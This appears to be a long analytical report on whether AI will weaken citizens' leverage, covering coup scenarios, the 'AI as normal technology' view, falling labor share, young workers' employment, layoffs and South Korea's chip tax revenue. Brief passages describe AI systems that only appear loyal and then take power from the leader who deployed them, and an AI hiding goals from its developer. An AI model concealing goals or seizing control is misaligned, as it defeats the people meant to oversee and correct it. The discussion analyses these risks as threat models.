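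In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said she did not expect a country like the United States to take away the vote. She imagined that parties would choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems, that candidates would compete over the size of state payments, and that a few rich people would decide foreign policy and investment. According to her interviewer, Qureshi, she thinks gradual changes could be just as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power. Davidson also takes gradual changes seriously, so he and Hadshar disagree mainly about emphasis.

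Hadshar connects the accounts persuasively. Displacement makes a seizure of power easier, and a leader who faces less resistance can in turn let AI companies keep more of the gains. The argument is hard to test, because elections could carry on as normal even if it were right. It would be more useful to check whether a change of government still changes policy toward the largest AI companies. Even that would be weak evidence, since companies influenced governments through lobbying long before AI.

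In another variant, AI systems take control themselves. Forethought describes how a leader might stage a coup with machines that only appeared loyal and then lose power to them. Citizens would see much the same signs beforehand in either case: machines replacing soldiers and officials, a few people with access to the strongest models, and outsiders unable to inspect those models. The two cases would differ in whether the systems really obeyed their owners, which ordinary people could not observe and the owners might misjudge.

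### Objections

Courts, legislatures, journalists, voters and most people who now hold power have strong reasons to resist a seizure of power. Hadshar replies that these checks developed for the speed at which people act, and that many of them depend on people whom AI may replace, such as civil servants who leak information or refuse orders. This reply is convincing once a government has automated its offices, but less so in the years before, when a leader would still need working institutions to approve the new systems. Forethought expects such a leader to use a crisis, when legislators and judges are more willing to give way.

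Rival AI developers also offer some protection. They can test one another's models and give a leader's opponents advice as good as the leader's. This works well against an ambitious company but much less well against a president, who decides which software the army's machines run and does not need better AI than everyone else. Having several weapons suppliers would not guarantee safety either if they all relied on the same company's models.

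Armed forces usually adopt new technology slowly. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that this worries her more than steady progress would, because an organization with little practice at vetting AI might suddenly have to buy a lot of it. She points out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. But the project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and a robot army would need factories, maintenance and training on a scale that would be hard to hide. Slow adoption is the best reason to doubt that anyone will stage a coup with machines by 2030. It is a weaker reason to doubt an executive coup, which could begin with software in government offices.

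Taking power is also easier than governing. In one Ghanaian case that Davidson describes, soldiers took over, discontent spread through society, and the soldiers eventually returned the country to a more democratic government. Davidson replies that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate. That assumes most of the displacement account is true. A new ruler would need machines to run hospitals, ports and power stations. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 only with mass production. Robots would also have to become much more capable. A ruler who seized power before such robots were available would still depend on human workers, and a general strike could do serious damage.

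Someone plotting to take power might also distrust the AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that a company able to hide loyalties in its AI should worry that the AI was hiding goals from the company. Davidson thought a company could reassure itself with private tests, but agreed that fear of losing control would make some companies hesitate.

### What should change first

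If the seizure account is right, the early changes will be in who controls force and who can use the best AI. Companies or governments would restrict the strongest models to a small circle, and armed forces and police would start using machines that need few human operators. Leaders would then replace officials who could block them, and only afterward openly break the law or ignore an election. Wages, employment and tax receipts could look normal throughout. The order is nearly reversed in the displacement account, where hiring and labor's share of income fall first.

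Buying drones proves little by itself. Whose orders the machines follow matters more. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to command enough military machines for a coup, that the machines refuse illegal orders, and that several independent AI developers contribute to their design. If a government rejected such rules while automating its forces, that would fit the seizure account and would be hard to explain under the continuity account.

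Restricted access is also an ambiguous sign, since a company may hold back a dangerous model for good reasons. A more worrying sign would be a model that executives and a president's staff used freely but that legislators, courts and independent auditors could not use or test.

Hidden loyalties in AI systems would produce no visible sign if they worked, so seeing no signs by 2030 would be only weak evidence against them. It would be stronger evidence against the other routes to power. For example, a coup that relies on machines is not yet possible in a country whose army still needs human crews for most of its weapons.

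## The view that leverage lasts, or is falling for reasons older than AI

The continuity account has two versions. In one, citizens keep most of their leverage because AI spreads slowly through workplaces and governments, while laws and elections continue to work. In the other, citizens are losing leverage because unions and democratic institutions have weakened, and both declines began long before people used chatbots.

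### Why capability is not use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades, as those did. They think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough.

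They separate four steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organizations eventually rearrange their work around them. Faster research speeds up only the first step. Electricity hardly raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

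Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same lag in early figures on AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In September 2025, they added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help it warn the doctor. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators often require caution.

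The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also explains how people would stay in control. Companies would audit AI systems, restrict what they can access and install automatic shutoffs, because regulators can withdraw a license and courts can make a company pay for harm. Cruise, a self-driving car company, took more risks than its rival Waymo and fell behind in large part because it then lost its license.

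Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Workers whose approval a system needs have leverage because they can refuse to give it. But how much leverage workers keep overall also depends on how many of them have such jobs. If a hypothetical company kept 50 of its 5,000 employees to oversee AI and replaced the rest, those 50 could bargain very well, but the other 4,950 could not bargain at all.

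Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, test their view on programmers, whose work AI does best and whose industry has few legal barriers to automation. They divide the job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it. AI shrinks the second part, but they argue that better models alone won't remove the other two. They think there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI passes some threshold of ability. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and its founder credited AI, they called this explanation "AI washing", which means blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons.

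They have also become more specific about what could prove them wrong. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In a note on automation at the AI company Anthropic, he wrote that people can keep control as long as they are involved at enough points, but that a fully closed loop could end that control.

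The original essay leaves out military AI, which is a large gap in the account. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after the essay, that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt anything. So slow adoption could delay displacement for years without preventing an executive coup.

### Whether votes need workers behind them

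Even if employers stopped needing most people, those people might keep their leverage through politics. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and a judge can order a government to pay someone who has never paid much tax. Pensioners are the best example, because they do little paid work, yet few politicians dare to offend them. British governments have promised since 2011 to raise the state pension each year by the highest of price inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%, and have suspended the promise only once. In the 2024 American election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with roughly half of those under 25.

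This is a serious problem for the view that political power simply follows economic usefulness. But pensioners live in states that still need workers, and this protects them. Workers expect to become pensioners, and most have parents who already are, so a government that abandoned the old would anger the people who fund it and staff its police. A government also can't easily disable elections or courts for pensioners alone, so pensioners benefit from workers' ability to defend those institutions as long as the government needs workers' cooperation.

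Many people also believe that pensioners earned their pensions through past work, and a 25-year-old whom no employer ever needed could not make that claim. People who have been unemployed for years also do little paid work, and they are politically weak almost everywhere even though they can vote.

However, people who lost their work to AI might resemble pensioners more than today's unemployed. There could be many of them, with time to organize and a shared interest in one or two government payments. American voters have already used the ballot against the AI industry by rejecting data centers in November 2026. The example of pensioners shows that a large group can keep political power without working, but no democracy has yet tested whether a whole population could.

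The argument also depends on elections and courts staying strong enough to bind a government that would rather ignore them. Earlier evidence was fairly encouraging, since Caselli and Tesei found that resource windfalls left the political system of democracies unchanged. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives a more guarded view, describing institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform to keep serving its purpose.

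### Losses that began before AI

Some of those institutions have been weakening for decades. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 20.1% of American employees belonged to a union in 1983, 10.1% in 2022 and 9.9% in 2024. Almost all of that decline came before ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. A union lets workers stop work together, which hurts an employer far more than one person leaving. Most American workers had lost that option, or never had it, before AI could do any of their jobs. Labor's share of income also began to fall before AI.

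Two other possible causes are harder to date. When a few companies employ most of the people in a trade, workers have fewer places to go if they leave, which weakens their bargaining position even when their work is essential. Political polarization could weaken voters in a similar way, because people who fear the other party enough will forgive their own party's leaders for breaking the rules, and leaders who know this have less to fear from an election.

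The largest body of evidence concerns democracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and other experts, gathered by the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg. It counts a country as autocratizing, or becoming less democratic, when small yearly falls in its score for electoral democracy add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2025, 44 countries with 41% of the world's population met that test, up from 12 countries with 9% in 2005. The trend goes back at least 25 years and has sped up over the last ten.

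AI can't have started this, and it probably doesn't explain much of the recent acceleration. Governments that are becoming more autocratic mostly use old methods. Among these 44 governments, 32 have increased media censorship and 30 have increased repression of civil society. The countries where Nord and colleagues see autocracy deepening include the Central African Republic, Mozambique and Togo, which are not among the leading users of AI. Protest movements had also begun to succeed less often before AI became capable.

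V-Dem's measure of the US legislature's power to check the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century, while its measure of election quality held steady. The country's overall democracy score also fell sharply. Only six one-year falls in any country's score since 2000 have been larger, and five of those were military coups. Nord and colleagues attribute the American decline to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. If they are right, an elected leader can go a long way toward an executive coup with ordinary human officials. That supports the view that the causes are older than AI, but it hardly counts against the seizure account, in which AI would make the same concentration of power easier and more complete.

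Older causes might also combine with AI to weaken citizens' leverage. An employer facing no union can automate without bargaining over who gains from it, and a president unchecked by the legislature can choose whose orders the army's machines will follow. *AI as Normal Technology* lists inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among the likely harms, with AI amplifying problems that already exist. Someone could therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption and still expect citizens to lose leverage.

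### How the account looks in late 2026

AI systems now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. GitHub, for example, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026).

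Most businesses have changed much less. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the full change could take a century.

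Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this gap between ability and use, and it is the best evidence for their view. They have always expected models to improve quickly, so impressive models alone aren't evidence against them. The way AI companies work also supports their view. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

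Low unemployment supports this view less than it seems to. In *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), HRD America reported an American unemployment rate of 4.0% for November 2026 but also described stalled hiring. Drago and Laine expect firms to stop hiring well before they start firing, so low unemployment with weak hiring fits early displacement about as well as it fits continuity. The average share of businesses using AI also hides a wide range, with the share above 60% among computing and publishing firms. If other industries catch up with those firms within a few years, the comparison with electricity will look poor.

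One of the essay's predictions is already in doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. This was one of only two areas they were concrete about. In spring 2025, professional forecasters led AI systems by 20 points per question in a comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus. For questions from May to August 2026, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best AI systems. The gap closed quickly, but the prediction survives for now because the AI systems only tied and such contests cover more than geopolitics.

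Evidence from AI research challenges the account more, because its authors say they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. AI is still far from doing that research without people. When Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

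The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, in which case no jobs will be left. That may be right in the long run, but we can infer much less from it about 2030, since a company can take years to adopt a system that could already do all of its work.

### What the account predicts by 2030

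If leverage lasts, AI use should keep growing without a sudden break in employment, and most people who lose one kind of work should find another at similar pay. Labor force participation should stay close to its earlier trend. Courts should make AI companies pay when their systems cause harm, and a newly elected government should be able to change policy toward those companies even when the companies object. Narayanan and Kapoor have also predicted that the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025.

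Slow adoption alone would not prove Narayanan and Kapoor right about leverage. A technology that takes thirty years to spread could still make most workers unnecessary, and in 2030 little would seem to have changed. They decline to predict what comes after the world they describe, so their account can't rule this out.

This view would be refuted if AI took over most of the work in several large industries by 2030, employment there fell sharply, and the people affected found nothing comparable elsewhere. The claim about votes could fail separately. If displaced workers became a large voting bloc and helped elect a government that promised them support, but could not get it to pay for support it could easily afford, that would suggest that the power of votes had always depended on the leverage people had as workers.

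If older causes explain citizens' loss of leverage, union membership and democracy scores should follow their existing trends, and the losses should be no worse where AI use is heaviest. Of the 18 countries that Nord and colleagues found becoming more democratic in 2025, ten were reversing an earlier decline, so losses from older causes can still be undone. If such recoveries stopped where governments had automated their offices and police but continued elsewhere, older causes would no longer be enough to explain the loss.

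## Is AI lowering labor's share of income?

American workers receive a smaller share of income than at any time since 1947, when the main official series begins. The displacement account predicts such a fall, but the share began falling around 2000, so the record low alone does little to distinguish between the accounts. The speed of the fall, the industries it comes from, and changes in pay are more useful evidence.

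### Two numbers that news reports mix up

The labor share is a simple ratio:

labor share = workers' wages and benefits ÷ total income from production

If a firm has $1 million left after paying its suppliers and spends $600,000 of that on its staff, its labor share is 60%. The other 40% covers profit, interest, rent, taxes and wear on equipment.

Two American series use this ratio. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports the first, which covers the business sector and includes an estimated wage for the self-employed. The second, from the Commerce Department, divides employees' compensation by gross domestic income, which is everything that people, firms and governments earn from production in the country. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives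 that share as 49.6% for the third quarter. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half of income.

The Commerce series includes government, where pay makes up most of measured output, but it leaves out the labor of the self-employed. It also counts the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. Comparing the two figures directly would therefore suggest a three-month fall of 3.2 percentage points that did not occur.

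The Bureau's series probably fell again in the third quarter. According to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), unit labor costs, or pay per unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. The labor share falls whenever unit labor costs grow more slowly than the prices businesses charge, so it will have dropped below 52.8% unless those prices fell too or the Bureau revised its earlier figures upward. Revisions can be large. Scheid (2026) reported a share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, but by November the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported 53.6% for that quarter.

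### How fast it is falling, and why inflation matters

Labor's share of income stood near 63% in the late twentieth century and has averaged about 55.5% since 2020, a loss of roughly a third of a point a year. It has fallen much faster recently, dropping 1.8 points in the year after the second quarter of 2025, when it was 54.6% (Fortune, 2026).

That looks like the acceleration the displacement account needs, but a piece of arithmetic makes it less impressive. The economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, breaks the percentage change in the share into three parts:

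change in labor share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

If AI were replacing workers, the effect should show up mainly in the last term, because firms would produce more per hour without paying more. *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that output grew 1.7% in the second quarter of 2026 on 0.3% more hours, so productivity grew about 1.4%. Pay grew 2.6%, so labor's share would have risen if prices had been stable. It fell because an oil shock pushed prices up faster than pay.

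The third quarter fits the AI explanation better, since productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, faster than pay. But quarterly productivity figures vary a lot. Over the year to that quarter, productivity rose 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which is close to the average since 1947.

### Where the fall came from

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked whether the decline in labor's share since the pandemic differs from earlier ones. A country's labor share can fall because industries pay workers a smaller share of their income, or because industries that already paid a smaller share grow relative to the rest. Suppose hospitals pay 80% of their income to workers and software firms pay 40%. If software grows from a tenth of the economy to a fifth and hospitals shrink by the same amount, the country's labor share falls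 by 4 percentage points, even though each industry still pays workers the same share of its income.

Liberty Street Economics' *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) separates these two effects across fourteen sectors for 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024, using wages and salaries without benefits. In all three periods, essentially all of the decline came from within industries. The broader labor share jumped in the pandemic recession, declined modestly in the recovery and then flattened, much as it did in cycles before 2000. The economists conclude that the recent decline isn't a new phenomenon.

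This is good evidence that something other than AI was lowering labor's share up to 2024, but it is weaker evidence about the present. The industry comparison stops in 2024, before AI systems could do long tasks on their own, and the share has since dropped instead of staying flat. Automation would also produce a fall within industries, so the method can't rule AI out. It shows only that the same pattern appeared twice before without AI.

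Other evidence also points to causes that predate the AI boom. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, quoted in Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, finds that returns on capital have been higher in the years since the pandemic than in the years before it. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind today's record margins mostly come from a decade of ordinary automation, cost cutting and capital spending. But Daco sees no reason for labor's share to stop falling at 50%.

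### How much of the fall is real

Some of the long decline comes from business owners taking their pay as profit. A dentist who owns her practice can take $300,000 as salary, or $150,000 as salary and $150,000 as profit. She does the same work either way, but the second choice lowers the measured labor share. American tax law has encouraged this since 1986, when a reform made it attractive to run a business as a "pass-through", whose profits are taxed only on the owner's personal return. The tax authorities require owners to pay themselves a reasonable wage, but as Platypus Economics explains, owners have a lot of room to decide what is reasonable.

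*The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) estimates that one third of the fall in the corporate sector's labor share between 1978 and 2017 would not have appeared if businesses had kept the legal forms they had before the reform. A Becker Friedman Institute summary puts the measured fall at 5 points, from 62.9% to 57.9%, so without that third it would be about 3.4 points. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, two of the economists who made the estimate, used it again in 2026, when the labor share was back in the news.

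The correction matters for citizen leverage because the dentist hasn't lost any leverage. But it applies to a change that took almost forty years, and relabeling on that scale can't easily explain a fall of nearly 2 points in a single year.

Statisticians' choices can also make the decline look bigger. The World Economic Forum's *Is the US labour share as constant as we thought?* (2016) reports that measured output rose when the Commerce Department began to count research spending as investment instead of an everyday business expense. The added income went to capital, and in the revised data the decline began in 1947. Firms now spend heavily on software and AI models, so this accounting choice will matter more by 2030 than it did then.

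The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, raises a different objection. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) points out that shareholders don't get all the income that doesn't go to wages. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew 68%. Rental income, much of it the rent homeowners are counted as paying themselves, grew 92%, and taxes on production and imports, which include tariffs, grew 87%. After-tax profits grew 113%, but companies kept most of the increase, and dividends and interest together grew only 52%.

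Long is right that a tariff can lower labor's share without any employer needing workers less. Long's point about retained profits is much less convincing, because shareholders own the profits a company keeps and usually benefit through a higher share price. Besides, leverage depends on whether employers can do without people, and a company that spends its profits on machines may be getting closer to doing so.

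### Arguments that AI will push the share down

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the most prominent official warning in a November 2026 speech at Yale, *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*. He said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, and that there was some evidence AI was raising productivity and creating new kinds of work. But according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he saw signs that AI was already replacing labor in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. What happens next depends largely on competition. If many companies sell similar AI, it becomes cheap and small businesses gain. If a few companies dominate, their owners take most of the returns and labor's share keeps falling. IANS's *US* (2026) reports that Barr also said workers' bargaining power would affect who benefits.

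Paul Krugman expects spending on data centers to lower labor's share of income, whether or not AI replaces workers. *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) argues that data centers are absorbing money that would otherwise have built houses and factories. A finished data center employs very few people, so demand for labor grows more slowly, and so do wages. This could lower labor's share well before 2030, but it would be a poor sign that AI is displacing workers. If investors lost interest in data centers, the effect would fade, and workers would be as hard to replace as they were before.

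### Why pay can rise while the share falls

Average pay is the labor share multiplied by output per worker. If output per worker rises from $100,000 to $120,000 while the share falls from 60% to 55%, average pay goes up from $60,000 to $66,000. The share would have to fall below 50% before pay went down.

Which of these things happens depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily employers can swap machines for people. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% compared with the cost of machines, firms will use 2% more machines per worker. Economists often put σ into this formula for output:

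Y = A(αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is the quantity of machines, L is labor, A is general productivity and α is the weight of machines in production. The table uses invented numbers. It sets α at 0.4, starts with one machine per worker, and then doubles the number of machines.

| Elasticity (σ) | Labor share before | Labor share after | Output per worker | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
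| 0.5 | 60% | 75% | +25% | +56% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | +32% | +32% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 54% | +35% | +22% |
| 3 | 60% | 49% | +37% | +11% |

Labor's share rises when machines are poor substitutes for people, because extra machines then make people scarce and valuable. If machines are good substitutes, their owners take most of the gain. Pay still rises in every row, but it would not rise if machines could replace people perfectly.

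AI lets machines do tasks they couldn't do before, an important effect that the table leaves out. In the formula, this raises α. With one machine per worker, raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 adds no output and cuts pay by a sixth. With ten machines per worker and σ equal to 1, the same change raises pay by about 5%, because there is so much equipment to use.

Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that rich countries are in the second position. In American data from 1954 to 2019, a 1% fall in the labor share is associated with a rise of about 2.4% in pay, and the falling share accounts for 16% of the growth in real wages. They also estimate that σ is 0.92, which is below 1, so adding machines would not have lowered the share on its own. Something else must have, such as machines taking over tasks.

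Autor and Kausik assume for this result that firms compete. They expect pay to fall along with labor's share if the share is falling because a few firms have gained the power to charge more or pay less. That is one reason Barr's point about competition matters so much. Autor and Kausik also warn that higher pay would not remove the political danger if workers own little of the capital.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

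The most closely watched evidence on AI and jobs comes from "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a paper first released in August 2025 by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment by age across occupations, which they ranked by how much of the work a language model could help with.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026) summarizes a revision released a year later. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the others. That leaves exposed young workers 19% behind, up from 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no such gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than firing more, which is how Drago and Laine expect displacement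 to begin. The losses are concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help them work.

Two economists at Google, which sells AI, think interest rates are a better explanation. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, note that almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when ChatGPT was about seven months old and its business version had not come out. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance and professional services, which are sensitive to borrowing costs. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar objection about timing.

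They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like one aimed at young workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or firing shrinks the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size. Advertisements for junior and senior jobs did fall roughly in parallel.

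This is a strong objection to attributing the early decline to AI, but a less convincing explanation of what followed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap kept growing through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work. They had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately.

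But they acknowledge serious weaknesses in their evidence. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it emerged before AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Other researchers disagree about whether there is any effect. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reviews studies that find declines among exposed young workers in the United States and Sweden. It also reviews one study in which the effect weakens after accounting for remote work, and two that find no distinct fall in junior hiring or rise in unemployment after language models arrived. AI probably explains some of the widening since 2024, but nobody yet knows how much.

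Even if AI explained the whole shortfall in young workers' employment, the effect on the labor share would be small. Suppose young people in exposed jobs earned 2% of all pay, an invented but plausible figure, and the missing 19% found no other work. Total pay would be about 0.4% lower, which would reduce a labor share of 52.8% by only 0.2 points. The shortfall matters as an early warning, but it can't account for the past year's fall in the labor share.

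### Layoffs

Goldman Sachs counts layoffs that companies blame on AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 208,000 since May 2023, compared with 319,000 extra construction jobs from data centers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the layoffs came in October 2026. These numbers are small, since American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

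They are also unreliable. A company may blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, as Narayanan and Kapoor think Block did, or may avoid mentioning AI to protect its reputation. The count also misses people whom companies would have hired if not for AI. Goldman's industry figures are more useful. In August its analysts found the effects limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, but by late October they saw them in finance, telecommunications and administrative services as well as technology.

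Goldman's economists think the larger effect is still to come. They forecast that AI could displace about 9% of workers, with most layoffs coming in a recession because companies have usually saved automation cuts for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Goldman expects another year of little hiring and few layoffs. Drago and Laine also predict that layoffs will come mostly in a recession. The prediction is reasonable, but only a recession will test it, and until then a forecaster can use it to explain away any number of years with few layoffs.

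### The same technology in other countries

Companies everywhere can buy much the same AI, so other countries provide a check on the American figures. Denmark has unusually detailed records on workers and employers. In a 2025 study that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had no effect on individual earnings or hours there, with estimates precise enough to exclude all but small changes. Employment of young workers had declined in Denmark too, but AI was not the reason. This is a reason for caution about the American figures, though the study predates the most capable systems. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which British firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior jobs.

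Outside the United States, the labor share has not fallen consistently. Karabarbounis documents declines in several countries up to 2022, but in the eleven other rich countries that Autor and Kausik examine, including Denmark, Germany and Japan, it rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021. Machines spread through all of those economies, so some of the American decline probably has causes specific to the United States, such as tax law or the power of the largest companies.

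### What would point to AI by 2030

If AI is lowering labor's share of income, the share should fall most in the industries that use AI most. Repeating the New York economists' calculation in 2030, with industries sorted by AI use, would test this. Software, finance and publishing should show large falls, while restaurants and construction should show little change. There is no sign of this pattern yet. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, finds that profits have grown much faster than the economy in most industries. Between 2019 and mid-2026, profits rose 303% in computers and electronics and 270% in information, but also 292% in chemicals (mostly drugs) and 590% in fossil fuels. Hiring of young people is the only measure that already shows changes concentrated in jobs exposed to AI.

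Labor's share is falling faster now than before 2022, but the oil shock accounts for much of the difference. If the Bureau's figure fell at the old rate of a third of a point a year, it would be between 51% and 52% in 2030. A figure well below 50%, after several years of normal inflation, would be hard to explain by the old trend. A recession would complicate the comparison, because labor's share usually rises when one begins and falls in the recovery.

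Falling real pay would be the most worrying change, since it would mean extra output no longer made up for labor's smaller share. Real hourly pay fell by 3.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), while Daco calls real pay flat to slightly down. But prices rose for everyone, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has barely changed in jobs exposed to AI compared with others. A pay gap between exposed and unexposed workers would be much better evidence of AI's effect than a fall in pay across all jobs.

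Denmark would be a stronger test than any of the American figures. Danish firms can use the same models, but few of the companies that profit from selling them are Danish, and American tax rules don't apply there. If labor's share drops by 2030 in the Danish industries most exposed to AI and holds steady in the rest, AI will be the most likely explanation.

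## Are governments coming to depend on a few AI firms for revenue?

If labor's share of income keeps falling, governments that rely on wage taxes will have to raise their rates or find money elsewhere. According to the displacement account, they will get it from the profits of AI companies and then need everyone else less, as rentier states do. South Korea and California already collect large sums from the AI boom. But both still need ordinary workers' taxes, and there is little sign so far that either has become less responsive to its citizens.

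Two figures would show whether a government is becoming dependent: the share of revenue that its largest few firms pay, and the share that comes from wages and consumption. The amounts collected matter too, because the second share can mislead. If profits triple while pay rises a little, wage taxes become a smaller share of revenue even though the government collects more from them.

### South Korea's two chipmakers

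South Korea is the leading case because AI data centers use huge numbers of memory chips, and two Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, make many of them. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026), the finance ministry expects the two to earn a combined operating profit of 638 trillion won in 2026, up from 91 trillion in 2025. It expects national tax revenue to rise by 28%, to 478.6 trillion won, or about $353 billion. The table's 2025 amounts for each tax are calculated from the growth rates in the forecast.

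| Trillion won | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax | 84.6 | 136.4 | 22.6% | 28.5% |
| Individual income tax | 130.4 | 152.4 | 34.9% | 31.8% |
| Value-added tax | 79.2 | 89.0 | 21.2% | 18.6% |
| Other taxes | 79.7 | 100.8 | 21.3% | 21.1% |

Taxes on personal income and consumption fall from 56% of revenue to 50%, but the amount they bring in grows by 15%. The shares are only a rough guide to who pays. Some of the extra income tax comes from chip workers' bonuses and a special Samsung dividend, so revenue depends more on the chip industry than the corporate tax share shows. But national taxes exclude social insurance contributions, which come mostly from wages.

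The ministry forecasts 216.7 trillion won of corporate tax and 180 trillion of income tax for 2027. Park (2026), in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*, notes that corporate tax last exceeded income tax in 2012, long before the AI boom. Corporate tax revenue has also fallen sharply before, from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024, when the chip market slumped.

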